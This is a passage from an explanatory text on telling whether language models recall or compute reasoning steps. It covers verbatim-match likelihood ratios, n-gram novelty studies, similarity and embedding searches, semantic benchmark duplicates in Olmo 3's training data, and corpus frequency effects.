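To use it, we take the odds of recall before the search and multiply them by the ratio. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the model recalled the text, which is odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

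| | Short span: "10 choose 4 = 210" | Long span: the whole solution, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled text with a match | 95% | 30% |
| Computed text with a match | 90% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 300 |
| Chance of recall after a match | 21% | 99% |
| Chance of recall after no match | 11% | 15% |

The short span has a match in nearly every case, whether the model recalled the solution or computed it, so finding one raises the probability of recall only from 20 to 21 percent. The long span has a match in less than a third of recalled solutions, because a model often changes some of the words when it recalls a solution. When the long span does have a match, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The lack of a long match is only weak evidence of computation, since most recalled solutions don't have one either.

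Many short matches don't easily add up to strong evidence. Even if twenty steps each had a ratio of 1.06 and were independent, the combined ratio would be only about 3. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a corpus that contains one common textbook calculation usually contains the others too.

To apply the formula to real data, a researcher needs to know how often computed text has a match. There is some evidence on how often ordinary prose has a match by chance.

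### Matches become rarer as spans get longer

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the training data. For example, in the sentence "we bake bread and sell the rolls today", three of the seven 2-grams are new relative to the ten-word bakery corpus from the previous section, as are four of the six 3-grams, four of the five 4-grams and all four 5-grams.

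They compared text from Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the cutoff of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The human text therefore can't be in the corpus or have been influenced by the model.

| Length in tokens | New in human text | New in Pythia's text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 98% | 93% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

About 2 percent of the 10-grams in new human writing occur in the Pile, compared with 7 percent of those in Pythia's text. If text that Pythia writes without recall matches the Pile as often as human writing does, about two in seven of Pythia's 10-gram matches are coincidence. This estimate is rough because one long copied passage contains hundreds of overlapping 10-grams. The longest match was 66 tokens in the human text and 376 in Pythia's. Many of Pythia's matches were software licenses and standard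 code. One 64-token piece of the Apache license occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

According to Merrill and colleagues, a 2021 study by McCoy and colleagues found the opposite in small models trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Only 2 to 3 percent of the models' 2-grams were new, compared with 6 percent in human text, but their longer n-grams were new more often than those in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that their own larger models and training data may explain the difference.

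The result can also depend on which human text is used for comparison. Merrill and colleagues first used documents held out from the Pile itself, as McCoy and colleagues had done with their corpus. A quarter of these documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4 percent of them appeared there in full. Compared with this text, Pythia seemed original at every length. It seemed to copy only when they compared it with human text from after the cutoff.

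Human writing is quite predictable. Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram model on human documents and found that, for more than half of all tokens, the longest matching context had only one continuation anywhere in the corpus. The human author chose that continuation in 75 percent of those cases. A model that continues a phrase as the training data does may therefore be doing what most writers would do.

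### Why thresholds from prose fail for math

Merrill and colleagues estimate that almost every span of 23 or more tokens should be new in text without contamination. They assume that the writer has at least 1.8 bits of choice at 90 percent of tokens, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. If each token leaves h bits of choice on average, a particular span of n tokens has a probability of about 2^(−hn). A corpus of N tokens would then contain about

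N × 2^(−hn)

copies of the span by coincidence. This falls below one when n is greater than log₂(N)/h. The Pile has 334 billion tokens, so log₂(N) is about 38.3. With h = 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, the limit comes to about 24 tokens.

For Olmo 3's pretraining mix, with 5.9 trillion tokens, the limit is 26 tokens. A corpus almost 18 times larger adds only about two or three. The amount of choice at each token affects the limit far more. In a worked solution, many tokens follow from earlier ones: after "10 choose 4 =", a correct solver has to write 210. If only one token in ten leaves 1.8 bits of choice and the rest leave none, h drops to 0.18 and the limit rises to about 236 tokens. This illustrative figure is probably too high, because the formula treats the entire corpus as math of the same kind. Still, a rule such as "25 matching tokens means recall" might work for a news article but fail badly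 for algebra.

Verbatim matches also become much rarer as the numbers get longer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on addition and searched about 2.58 million post-training records for the same equations. Of the 98 different equations at each length, the search found 76 of the two-digit ones, one of the four-digit ones (9999 + 1 = 10000) and none of the six-digit ones.

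This is roughly what we would expect from the number of possible sums. There are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, so a few million records can easily contain most of them, but there are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers. A match for 56 + 19 = 75 is therefore almost no evidence of recall, while a match for 4,683 + 2,957 = 7,640 would be a good reason to open the document and check what else it shares with the trace.

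The model could solve long sums that its post-training data didn't contain. Dalton compared answers with and without written steps on 291 problems where the final model finished both. With written steps, it got 271 right. Only 128 of the problems had two digits, so it solved at least 143 of the 163 longer ones, even though Dalton found just one of the longer equations in the post-training data. However, Dalton didn't search the much larger pretraining data, and searched only for the equation in each problem, not for the lines of reasoning that the model wrote.

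### Stock phrases

Reasoning traces also contain a lot of ordinary language, and much of it matches for reasons unrelated to the problem. Willison (2025) gives a clear example in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. It comes from the OLMoTrace trial described in the previous section, for which Willison had asked Olmo 3 32B Think to write a conference bio.

One of the matches, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a training document about someone else, in New York City. Another, "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the", came from a general text about innovation and responsibility. Both phrases stop right before the specific information. Neither includes the response's false claims, such as that Willison works at Anthropic.

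This was one response to one prompt that wasn't a math problem, so we can't use it to estimate how common such matches are. But it suggests checking whether a match in reasoning text includes anything specific to the problem. "Let me double-check this" could come from any trace, while "The remaining 37 rolls sell for $3 each" contains two numbers and the situation they describe, so a match for it is more likely to come from a copy of the bakery problem.

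The reasoning trace in Willison's trial began with "Okay, the user wants me to". Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in the mid-training data of Olmo 3 7B. A model trained on this data very likely learned the opening from it. The model recalls the word in a broad sense, but "Okay" isn't a recalled step as defined here, because the model didn't learn it for this problem and would write it before thousands of unrelated ones.

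Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They gave well-known chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and searched for the responses in 10 terabytes of web text. They counted a passage as reproduced if at least 50 characters in a row matched. For most models, between 7 and 15 percent of their output met this standard.

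Some of these passages were distinctive, such as GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Others were clichés, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". A length cutoff can't separate the two kinds. Almost every response contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5 percent contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. The AIME step is about 40 characters long, and matches of that length are very common even in prose.

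Aerni and colleagues examined the longest match from each of nine models, and six of these matches contained code, although none of the prompts asked for code directly. Some of the code was boilerplate that programmers always write in much the same way, but some included comments and variable names that were unlikely to match by chance. Similarly, in math, a match that includes an odd choice of variable names is less likely to be a coincidence than a match on a standard formula.

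### Text without a match

Matches can mislead, and research on creative writing gives a reason to doubt that text with no match is a sign of original thinking. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers rate expressions in short fiction by people and by AI models. They counted an expression as creative if it was original and also made sense, both alone and in its context. They used the ∞-gram model to measure how new each expression was compared with the training data of two OLMo models.

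More novel expressions were more likely to be rated creative, but the link was weak. Among the quarter of expressions with the highest novelty, about 91 percent of the ratings were not "creative". About 25 percent of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", whose effect depends on the passage around it.

For the OLMo models, more novel expressions were also less likely to make sense in context, so some of what looks new in a model's text is just badly written. Saakyan and colleagues found no such effect in the human writing.

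The incorrect equation "83 × 947 = 78,611" probably has no match in any corpus, and the correct version, which ends in 78,601, probably doesn't either. A study that counts unmatched steps as computed would credit the model with computing both. It makes sense to check whether each step is correct before interpreting the lack of a match.

### Controls a study would need

To find out how many matches are coincidence, a study needs text that can't come from the model's recall, such as human solutions written after the data cutoff. A researcher could collect such solutions to the same kinds of problems, check that they aren't in the corpus, and run the same search on them. The share of human steps with a match, at each length, gives a first estimate of how often computed steps match.

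Aerni and colleagues did this for prose. Their human texts were stories, answers to requests for simple explanations, and movie reviews, all posted after the models' cutoff dates. In all three groups, the typical human text had no match of 50 characters or more. For some models, such matches made up 7.5 percent of the typical response. That gap is good evidence that the models' matches are not all coincidence.

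The human text used for comparison has to be the same kind of writing as the model's. In the same study, models reproduced at least three times as much text in explanatory writing as in creative writing, and some reproduced ten times as much. Worked solutions are more formulaic than either, so Reddit posts would be a poor comparison for them.

Human texts can also contain copied passages. The movie reviews had a median overlap of zero but an average above 7 percent. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews with the most overlap and found that 101 copied older reviews from the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites. People who post math solutions online copy too, so a study should look at medians and inspect the extreme cases by hand.

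A count of exact matches is easy to misread without a human comparison. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026) compares product reviews that models wrote in the style of particular people with sample reviews by those people. DeepSeek 3.2 repeated 34 to 47 sentences exactly, fewer than the 58 that the people repeated from one set of their own reviews to another, so its count alone is not evidence of copying. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 690 to 743 and was clearly reusing the samples.

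Human solutions will still give too low an estimate of coincidental matches for a model like Olmo 3 Think. The model learned its writing style from millions of synthetic traces, so even its computed steps will tend to match that data more often than a person's would. A better baseline is the model's own reasoning on problems that first appeared after the cutoff. Aerni and colleagues tried a version of this with news articles and found almost twice as much overlap when models wrote about events from before their cutoff as when they wrote about later events.

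A study of reasoning could combine both comparisons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of the model's steps have a match on old problems and 18 percent on new ones. The 12-point drop could reflect recall, but the old problems might also use more common calculations. If newly written human solutions match 16 percent of the time on the old problems and 14 percent on the new ones, the difference between the problems accounts for about 2 points, and the remaining 10 are a better estimate of recall.

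Several smaller details can distort the count:

- Traces often begin by restating the problem. If the problem is in the training data, this text will match, even though the model copied it from the prompt. Aerni and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting from each match the longest stretch it shared with the prompt.
- The way a model picks its next token can matter. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, 93 percent of Pythia's 10-grams were new with ordinary random sampling, but only 69 percent when the model always took the most likely token. Aerni and colleagues saw almost no effect of this kind in chatbots. It is safest to use the same setting throughout.
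- Larger models match more. The average match that ended at a given token was 4.2 tokens long for the smallest Pythia model and 6.2 for the largest, so a comparison between models of different sizes needs a baseline for each.

A few more searches can also test a match on a single equation. After finding "10 choose 4 = 210", one can search for "9 choose 4 = 126" and "11 choose 4 = 330" in the same notation. If the corpus contains these too, it probably contains most small calculations of this type, and the original match is weak evidence of recall. If it contains only the original equation, in a document about a lottery, the match is worth investigating further.

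All these controls estimate how often computed text has a match. The likelihood ratio also requires the match rate for recalled text, which is harder to estimate because it takes examples where recall is already certain. Solutions that the model continues word for word from their opening lines could serve as examples. But verbatim search is best at finding this kind of recall, so the resulting ratio would be too high for solutions the model remembers more loosely. Retraining a model without certain documents gives more direct evidence of recall but takes much more compute.

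### A search for the answers to reasoning steps

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for documents that contained the answers to a model's reasoning steps and asked whether those documents influenced the model's output. Two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. The reasoning questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving 5x + 21 = 91. A typical factual question asked for the world's tallest mountain and its height.

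The study sampled 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) because processing all the pretraining data was not possible. For each question, it ranked the documents by influence, an estimate of how much each document raised the probability of the model's response. Such a ranking can distinguish documents that merely contain the right text from those that affected the model.

Next they searched for the answers, using keywords and a larger Cohere model, and checked the results by hand. They accepted more than verbatim matches. For the step 4 + 2 = 6, they also accepted 2 + 4 = 6, the same sum in words, or the sum as part of a longer calculation. They counted a full answer as found even if its steps were spread over different documents.

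A search of the 500 most influential documents for each question found the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, it found a full answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

Perhaps the answers to the reasoning questions just weren't in the sample. To check this, Ruis and colleagues also searched a random subset of the 5 million documents. These are the totals they report:

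| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the answer to a reasoning step | 43 | 7 |
| Of these, in the top 0.02% by influence | 9 | 4 |
| Documents with the full answer to a factual question | 73 | 17 |
| Of these, in the top 0.02% by influence | 35 | 15 |

For the smaller model, 34 of the 43 documents containing a step's answer ranked outside the top 0.02 percent. The text of the step was in the sample, but the document seems to have had little to do with the model writing it, as expected for a coincidental match. Documents with factual answers were much more likely to rank near the top, which makes sense if the model had learned the facts from them. The larger model had only seven documents with step answers, too few for a firm comparison.

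The two kinds of count aren't equivalent, because a document counted toward the first row if it had the answer to any single step, while the third row required a full answer. The search of the random subset found only one more full answer to a reasoning question, for the smaller model. Its two steps were in separate documents, ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The researchers also searched the top of the ranking more thoroughly than the rest, which inflates the share of top documents for both kinds of question.

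These counts come from part of a sample, so they don't measure how many copies of each answer the full pretraining data contains. The sample could also have missed a few rare documents that the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, because the steps are very simple and many of their answers were in the sample without being influential.

The highly ranked documents often showed how to solve the same type of problem with different numbers. Documents with the method in code or math notation were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A verbatim search for the steps of a particular solution would miss these documents.

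The influence estimates left out the fine-tuning data, which may contain many worked solutions in the style the model later uses. The AIME match came from this kind of data. Cohere's training data is also private, so other researchers can't extend the search to the rest of it.

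## Solutions stored in other words: searching by similarity and meaning

An exact search misses a solution that the model learned from a text with different words or symbols. Take a problem from the MATH benchmark: two numbers have a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, and the task is to find the larger one. A model might write:

> Let x + y = 25 and x − y = 11. Adding the equations gives 2x = 36, so x = 18.

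Suppose the training data doesn't contain this text but does contain one of these:

| Version | Text in the training data |
|---|---|
| Reworded | The two numbers add up to 25 and differ by 11. Twice the larger one is therefore 25 + 11 = 36, which makes it 18. |
| Renamed | Let a + b = 25 and a − b = 11. Adding the equations gives 2a = 36, so a = 18. |
| New numbers | Let x + y = 139 and x − y = 19. Adding the equations gives 2x = 158, so x = 79. |

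An exact search for the model's solution misses all of these versions. The reworded and renamed versions solve the same problem and end in 18, so a model that learned the answer from either one recalled it. The version with new numbers contains neither 36 nor 18. A model that learned from it may have learned to add the equations, but it still has to work out 25 + 11 and halve the result. Researchers disagree about whether reusing a method in this way is recall.

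Exact search is less useful when developers have already cleaned their training data. They usually remove benchmark questions by looking for shared n-grams, so most of the copies that remain are ones an exact search would also miss. The developers of the K2-Horizon models, for example, looked for shared 8-grams, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that this misses paraphrased or translated questions.

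### Edit distance and MinHash

The edit distance between two texts, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. MinHash instead estimates how many n-grams the texts share. If A and B are their sets of n-grams, the Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of n-grams that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in at least one. This is how the three versions compare with the model's solution, counting edits in characters and using 3-grams of words, numbers and symbols without punctuation:

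| Version | Edit distance | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 6 | 6/36 = 0.17 |
| New numbers | 9 | 11/31 = 0.35 |
| Reworded | dozens | 0 |

Neither measure detects the reworded version. The version with new numbers has twice the Jaccard similarity of the renamed one, although only the renamed one contains the answer. Renaming a variable breaks many n-grams because the letter recurs, while each number appears only once.

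Edit distance takes a lot of computation to run across a whole corpus. A suffix array doesn't help much, because a single edit near the start of a text moves it to a different part of the sorted list. Researchers therefore tend to use edit distance as a second filter. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) first finds passages of the Pile with a similar meaning, then uses edit distance to pick out those that are slight variations on the same boilerplate.

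MinHash takes much less computation. It uses a scrambling function to turn every n-gram into a number and keeps only the smallest number from each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, J. With 100 different functions, the share of numbers that match is a good estimate of J, and the program stores just 100 numbers per document. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists GPT-3 and Pythia among the models whose developers used methods of this kind to remove near-duplicate documents. But MinHash normally compares whole documents, so it would miss a two-line solution on a long page of homework answers.

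Near-duplicates are worth searching for because models learn from them. For *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), the same three researchers inserted invented 100-token passages, along with altered copies, into the training data of four models. They measured how easily a model's probabilities revealed that it had trained on the original passage. A copy with 10 percent of its tokens replaced added at least 0.6 times as much to this memory as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

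Paraphrased copies helped the model memorize the original mainly through the tokens they shared with it, and little through shared meaning. This suggests that reworded solutions do little to help a model repeat a particular text. But the experiment measured memory for exact strings, so we can't conclude from it whether a model can learn from a reworded solution that the answer is 18.

### Swapping words inside an exact search

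A newer tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), combines the speed of a suffix array with some tolerance for different words. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The program starts with the first word of the query, lists similar words, and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. It then extends the remaining candidates by one word and checks the corpus again. The list stays short because most combinations of similar words never occur in real text. The program also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the".

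On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95 percent of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes including the text, compared with 9.9 terabytes for an infini-gram index without the text.

Yoneda and colleagues used the tool to look for leaked questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the soft search flagged 36 more. The researchers read these 36 and judged 18 to be the same question with small changes, such as an added comma, 11 to be the same question with different numbers, and 7 to be false alarms. The problem about 25 and 11 is among those with different numbers. The corpus has the version with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

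The small number of extra finds doesn't show that reworded questions are rare. SoftMatcha 2 replaces one word at a time, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss the reworded solution above.

### Embeddings and late interaction

To find a thorough rewording, a search has to compare whole passages by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a single vector, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

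cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The search embeds the model's solution and retrieves the passages with the nearest vectors.

Embeddings handle differences in wording well but handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, such as stakes of 20 and 5 percent. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This task requires comparing sizes, which is harder than noticing that two numbers differ. Still, the result suggests that embeddings may work poorly for finding reasoning steps, since solutions to different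 problems often differ only in their numbers.

Late interaction keeps more detail by storing a vector for every token. For each token in the query, the program finds the most similar token in the passage, and then it adds up these similarities:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and dⱼ is the vector of the j-th passage token. A passage with no token similar to "25" gets a lower score, whereas a single vector for the whole passage may be almost the same with or without such a token.

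The drawback of late interaction is storage. For a collection of nine million passages, *ColBERTv2* (2021) reports an index of 154 gibibytes for the original method and 16 to 25 after compression, with searches taking 50 to 250 milliseconds. Splitting Olmo 3's pretraining mix into passages of 512 tokens would produce about 11.5 billion, over a thousand times as many. Researchers therefore tend to find candidates with ordinary embeddings and use late interaction only to rank them.

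Some developers now also use embeddings to clean training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check of post-training data for both verbatim overlap and similarity of meaning. The check removed 20,671 samples, which matched 6 percent of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded benchmark problems. They embedded all the post-training data of the Instruct model, which answers without a long reasoning trace, and a random 1 percent of the pretraining and mid-training data. Embedding this text, about 260 gigabytes in total, took two days on eight H100 processors.

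They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark item. For two programming benchmarks, they took candidates from the 0.1 percent of training items with the highest cosine similarity to each problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged up to 100 candidates per problem from each training dataset, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones Flash flagged.

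To test Gemini as the judge, the researchers labeled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs they considered the same task and at most 5.5 percent of those they considered different. It did worse when the benchmark problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4 percent of such pairs for one benchmark and 16.5 percent for the other.

| Benchmark | Type of problem | What the search found |
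|---|---|---|
| MBPP | short Python exercises | semantic duplicates of 100% of problems |
| CodeForces | programming competitions | semantic duplicates of 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | logic grid puzzles | exact copies of at least 49.5% of problems, few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | murder mysteries | no duplicates |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. Standard cleaning methods would have caught few of the semantic duplicates. All the tested methods together removed only 10.87 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57 percent of the MBPP pairs.

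These figures don't mean that the model could recall the answers to three quarters of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the pairs by type. In 63.2 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9 percent of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements were different and only the algorithm was the same. Plain rewordings in the same language made up 9.9 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 19.3 percent of the MBPP pairs.

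In one MBPP pair, the benchmark problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training problem is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a model that learned the training problem would still have to work out this conversion.

### Training on the duplicates

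The same researchers also tested what a model learns from duplicates. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct (trained it further on a small dataset) on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's problems, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original problems from that half, which they call "seen", and on the unseen other half.

They made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR they wrote new stories around the same underlying logic, for ZebraLogic they paraphrased the puzzles, and for MBPP they paraphrased the tasks and wrote different Python solutions. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on the training items with the most similar embeddings that were not duplicates. The table shows accuracy in percent:

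| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies, seen half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact copies, unseen half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates, seen half | 85.8 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| Semantic duplicates, unseen half | 86.2 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Similar items, not duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised MuSR accuracy by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves of the benchmark. The model can't have recalled the unseen answers from this fine-tuning, so it must have learned something about how to solve such mysteries. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and combining paraphrases with reordered clues and new categories lowered accuracy to about 28 percent.

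Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization when gains reach the unseen half of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. After training on MuSR duplicates, accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed near 28 percent. But the model was already close to guessing on that test, so a modest improvement might not have shown up. The control for ZebraLogic is a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The best-matched control is HumanEval, another set of Python problems, where training on MBPP duplicates raised accuracy from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. The evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is therefore fairly weak.

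The control with similar items produced no such gain on any benchmark, which supports the claim that a shared topic isn't enough. This evidence is more convincing for MBPP than for MuSR, because even the nearest training items weren't very close to the MuSR problems, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.4.

A second experiment used a more realistic dose. By the team's estimate, each MBPP problem has roughly 4 semantic duplicates for every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by making four duplicates of each of 125 problems and mixing them into a set of 10,000 examples. The dose per problem is realistic, but duplicates made up 5 percent of the whole set. These are the accuracies after ten passes through the data, with the seen half first and the unseen half second:

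| Model | No duplicates | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 / 51.0 | 75.5 / 51.2 | 69.4 / 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 / 59.0 | 99.2 / 65.6 | 73.6 / 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 / 63.3 | 100.0 / 75.0 | 77.6 / 74.7 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen problems by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo, part of this difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

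The difference between seen and unseen problems is better evidence of recall. With exact copies, both Qwen models got almost every seen problem right but did 25 to 34 points worse on unseen ones, as expected if they had memorized particular answers. With semantic duplicates, the difference was only 3 to 7 points, and most of what the models learned also helped on problems without a duplicate. So even a confirmed semantic duplicate in the training data is limited evidence that the model recalled the solution to that problem.

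### The novelty of SmolLM's output

While Spiesberger and colleagues started from benchmark problems, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) started from text that models generated. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, they compared this text with the models' complete pretraining corpora. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, predecessors of SmolLM3, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

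Their search first splits the corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and uses embeddings to find the 100 chunks closest to a model's output. It then cuts the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and uses ColBERTv2 to find the best match for each piece among those 100 chunks.

Raw scores are hard to interpret because even new human writing gets a substantial score, and the typical score depends on length and subject. The researchers therefore divide each score by the median for human text of the same kind and length. A result above 1 means the output is closer to the corpus than typical human text.

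When the models continued a human document, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without a document to continue, both stayed closer to their training data, though less so in longer outputs. Larger SmolLM2 models were closer to it than smaller ones. Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had suggested.

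For math, they used correct answers to GSM8K problems, with the benchmark's own solutions as the human text. Most scores were close to 1, and the researchers point out that there are few ways to write a correct solution to such a problem. A reasoning step can therefore closely resemble text in the corpus by coincidence, just as many short equations have coincidental verbatim matches.

One of their examples shows how little a single score means. A car in the fast lane travels 480 miles at 60 miles per hour, and the model must work out how long a car at half that speed would take. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 base model divided 60 by 2 to get 30, then divided 480 by 30 to get 16 hours. The instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, wrote the same two calculations in almost the same words. The base model's solution scored 1.31 and the instruction-tuned model's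 scored 0.73. This difference doesn't justify concluding that one model recalled the solution and the other computed it.

Instruction-tuned models generally had lower scores, and Davydov and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning makes output more novel. However, their index covers only the pretraining data, so a model that repeats a worked example from its instruction tuning would also look novel. They mention one such case, a stock reply about being an AI that the tuning probably taught.

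Embedding the corpora took most of the project's roughly 8,000 GPU hours, and the text chunks and indexes fill about 20 terabytes. Later searches take much less compute. Davydov and colleagues released the indexes but caution that their scores are for comparing groups of outputs, not for identifying memorized content.

### When similarity looks like recall

A similarity search misses fewer recalled solutions than an exact search, but it also returns many documents from which the model recalled nothing. For MBPP, only 40 percent of the training items in the top 0.1 percent by similarity were duplicates, even under Spiesberger and colleagues' broad definition. Almost none were duplicates below a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Even with a strict threshold of 0.8, only 60 to 85 percent were.

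The remaining errors are a particular problem for math. A search for the solution with 25 and 11 could easily rank the one with 139 and 19 first, because the two share a topic, method and wording. A researcher who treats similarity as evidence of recall would then count the top-ranked document as a source for the answer 18, even though it doesn't contain that answer.

It helps to combine the two kinds of search. An embedding search can find candidate documents, and an exact search within each one can check for the problem's numbers, here 25, 11, 36 and 18. A document with all four probably solves the same problem, while a model could have learned at most the method from a document with none of them. The check must also cover other notation, such as "thirty-six". It won't work for proofs or puzzles without numbers, where a person or a language model has to compare the content.

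Sampling is another limitation. Searching 1 percent of the pretraining data is enough to show that duplicates are common, but it would miss a document with the solution to a particular problem 99 times out of 100.

### Is it recall to reuse a method?

By the definition used so far, a model computes the step 2x = 36 if it would correctly write 2x = 158 for the problem with 139 and 19. Its knowledge that adding the equations removes y may still come directly from a textbook.

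Ruis and colleagues argue that reusing a method in this way is "unlike retrieval". In their influence estimates, a document that influenced one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type with different numbers. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task they tested, and most strongly for finding the slope of a line. It didn't hold for factual questions, where each answer depended on its own set of documents. Single documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. We would expect this if the models had learned a general procedure from many examples.

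The opposing view is that language models do approximate retrieval, producing outputs that blend similar training documents. A model trained on a hundred sum-and-difference problems can solve the next one mostly by matching its type, copying the steps and filling in the numbers. The same applies to Nwadike and colleagues' hypothetical model, trained on 10,000 questions in the style of GSM8K. Ruis and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they only compared questions within the same narrow task, and a stored template would also draw on the same documents whatever the numbers were.

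Both sides can agree that the model computes the arithmetic, so they disagree about whether it also computes the plan. Changing only the numbers can't settle this, because the same plan still works. Changing how the quantities relate is more informative. Suppose the two numbers still add up to 25, but the larger is now 4 more than twice the smaller. The answer is still 18, because 18 + 7 = 25 and 2 × 7 + 4 = 18. But adding the equations x + y = 25 and x − 2y = 4 no longer removes y. A model that reuses the old template unchanged would calculate (25 + 4) / 2 = 14.5, while a model that looks for a step that eliminates a variable would subtract the equations instead.

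A supporter of the retrieval view could reply that the training data also contains worked examples of subtracting equations, and that the model just used a different template. This reply is hard to refute for common types of problem. The two views make different predictions mainly for problems whose method appears nowhere in the training data. Showing that a method is missing would require searching all of that data by meaning.

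## Comparing corpus counts with model probabilities across whole tasks

The searches described so far look for the source of one piece of text. They can't easily settle whether a model solves a whole type of problem by recall, because the source could always exist in a form that the search misses. Another approach is to count how often the numbers or phrases in many problems occur in the corpus, then check whether the model is more accurate or more confident where the counts are higher. Higher counts should help the model more if it retrieves its answers than if it computes them.

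### Common numbers in arithmetic

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tried this with arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used three models that EleutherAI, the developer of Pythia, had trained on the Pile. The largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. Given a few solved examples, it answered questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" without writing any steps.

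The researchers counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile. They then calculated a performance gap:

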